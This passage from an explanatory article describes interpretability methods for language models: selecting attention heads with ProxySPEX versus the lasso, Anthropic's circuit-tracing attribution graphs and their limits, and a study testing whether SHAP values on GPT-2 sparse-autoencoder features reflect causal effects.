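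The same method can select parts of a model instead of parts of its input. Butler and colleagues treated the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, which move information between words, as features. They used ProxySPEX and the lasso separately to choose which heads to keep in a few layers, switched off the rest, and tested the model on questions about American history. The model stayed more accurate with the heads selected with ProxySPEX than with those selected with the lasso. This experiment directly tests the effect of omitting features, and the result suggests that the lasso discarded heads that mattered in combination with others.

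### Freezing part of the model

Attention heads do too many different jobs to be good units of explanation, so researchers look for smaller parts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents the numbers inside a language model as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable things, such as the word "digital" or mentions of a sport.

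In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, a network related to the sparse autoencoder, to trace how internal features lead from a prompt to the next token. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and layers called MLPs process it at each position. The researchers trained the transcoder to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features.

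When the transcoder replaced the MLPs in a small 18-layer model, the combined model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts, so on its own it was a poor substitute for the original.

To get closer, the researchers build a separate version for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back as fixed amounts. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine where each position gets its information, and the factors that rescale numbers between layers. With these parts fixed, the input to any internal feature t is a weighted sum:

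input to t = Σ (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The sources s are earlier features, the tokens of the prompt, and the errors. Each direct contribution is a weighted sum, but the whole version isn't, because a feature becomes active only if its input passes a threshold. The researchers draw these contributions as a graph that leads from the prompt to the output.

These weights come from the parameters of the original model and the transcoder, whereas LIME's come from a regression. The version for one prompt has perfect fidelity on that prompt because the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed. Ameisen and colleagues point out that it may still use different mechanisms from the original. They compare it to a tangent, which matches a curve at one point and moves away from it elsewhere.

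A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it to the features and connections that most influence the output. With the default settings, this typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 percent. That compares well with the five-bar chart for the applicant with 21 problems, which left out 62 percent of her score. But the missing fifth of the behaviour could still determine which of two almost equally likely words the model produces.

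After pruning, hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so the researchers simplify the graph further by grouping similar features by hand to produce a readable diagram. The graph shows what the errors contribute but not where they come from.

### Testing the graph on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis. To test it, they change internal features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They usually reverse a feature's activity instead of setting it to zero.

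One graph describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. In the graph, one path works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became the one that 9 plus 9 would give. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

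Across prompts, they found that the results of the interventions generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. This is much better evidence than a fidelity score because it comes from changing causes inside the original model. But like the masking tests that Peters lists, the interventions covered only the features that the graphs had kept, not the ones that pruning removed.

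The frozen attention patterns cause a different problem, because the method doesn't explain why the model directs its attention where it does. In another test, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a clear path to the output, but "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" works mainly by changing where the model directs its attention. If they are right, it would be wrong to conclude from the graph that the word is unimportant.

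Pruning removes features whose measured influence is small, but freezing attention patterns hides any effect a feature has by changing those patterns, however large. The interventions couldn't reveal such effects because the researchers kept the patterns frozen during those tests too. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic says only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Two months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presented a way to explain attention patterns and add them to the graphs.

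### Can SHAP find the internal features that matter?

SHAP offers a simpler way to rank internal features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested it on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features and trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. One probe was a weighted sum and the other a small neural network. SHAP then gave each feature a value for its contribution to the probe's output.

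To measure a feature's actual effect, the researchers changed it inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They compared SHAP values with the size of this effect, which they call importance, and separately with its direction.

In a test that increased each of 116 commonly active features, SHAP values averaged over many sentences had a rank correlation with importance of 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural one, but no reliable correlation with direction. On the neural probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed much better with one another, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods was therefore a poor indicator of whether they correctly described what happened inside GPT-2.

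The low correlations may come from differences between the probes and GPT-2, so they don't show that SHAP described the probes badly. SHAP's values are exact for the linear probe. A probe can use any internal feature that carries information about sentiment, including one that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose between the two words.

The researchers also tested whether SHAP values calculated for one sentence predict effects in that sentence better than averages do. For each of 100 sentences, they combined the 20 features with the largest values for that sentence and the 20 with the largest averages. They set each feature to zero inside GPT-2 and measured the effect. The table gives the mean rank correlations with these effects.

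| Probe and features compared | Importance, values for the sentence | Importance, average values | Direction, values for the sentence | Direction, average values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.135 | −0.158 |
| Linear, active only | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Neural, all | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Neural, active only | 0.077 | 0.371 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

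When Xie and Al-Moubayed included all features, SHAP values for the single sentence scored far better than averages at predicting importance, but when they compared only active features, this advantage disappeared for the linear probe and reversed for the neural one. Many features with large averages are inactive in any given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. SHAP values for the sentence reflect which features are active, so they scored better in the full comparison by avoiding the inactive ones.

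The advantage in direction remained, because knowing which features are active doesn't show which way they push. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction in individual sentences. For the linear probe, the formula shows how this can happen. A feature's average SHAP value is

weight × (average activity in the test sentences − average activity in the comparison sentences)

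Both groups of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the size and sign of the difference between them are largely due to chance. In a single sentence, an active feature is usually above its average, so its SHAP value usually has the same sign as its weight. The weight's sign is informative, since the linear probe's weights correlated with direction at 0.41 in the test on 116 features.

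The single-sentence values keep their advantage partly because the averages perform poorly. Restricting the test to active features barely changed the single-sentence values' correlations with direction, which stayed between 0.09 and 0.15, but the gap grew because the averages did worse. Correlations this low are not enough to tell which way a particular feature pushed the output.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP gave a higher rank to a feature whose activity had changed than to a randomly chosen one 79 percent of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, the figure was 52 percent, close to chance. Yet GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77 percent of the deletions. They suggest that a deletion affects many internal features, each too slightly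 to detect.
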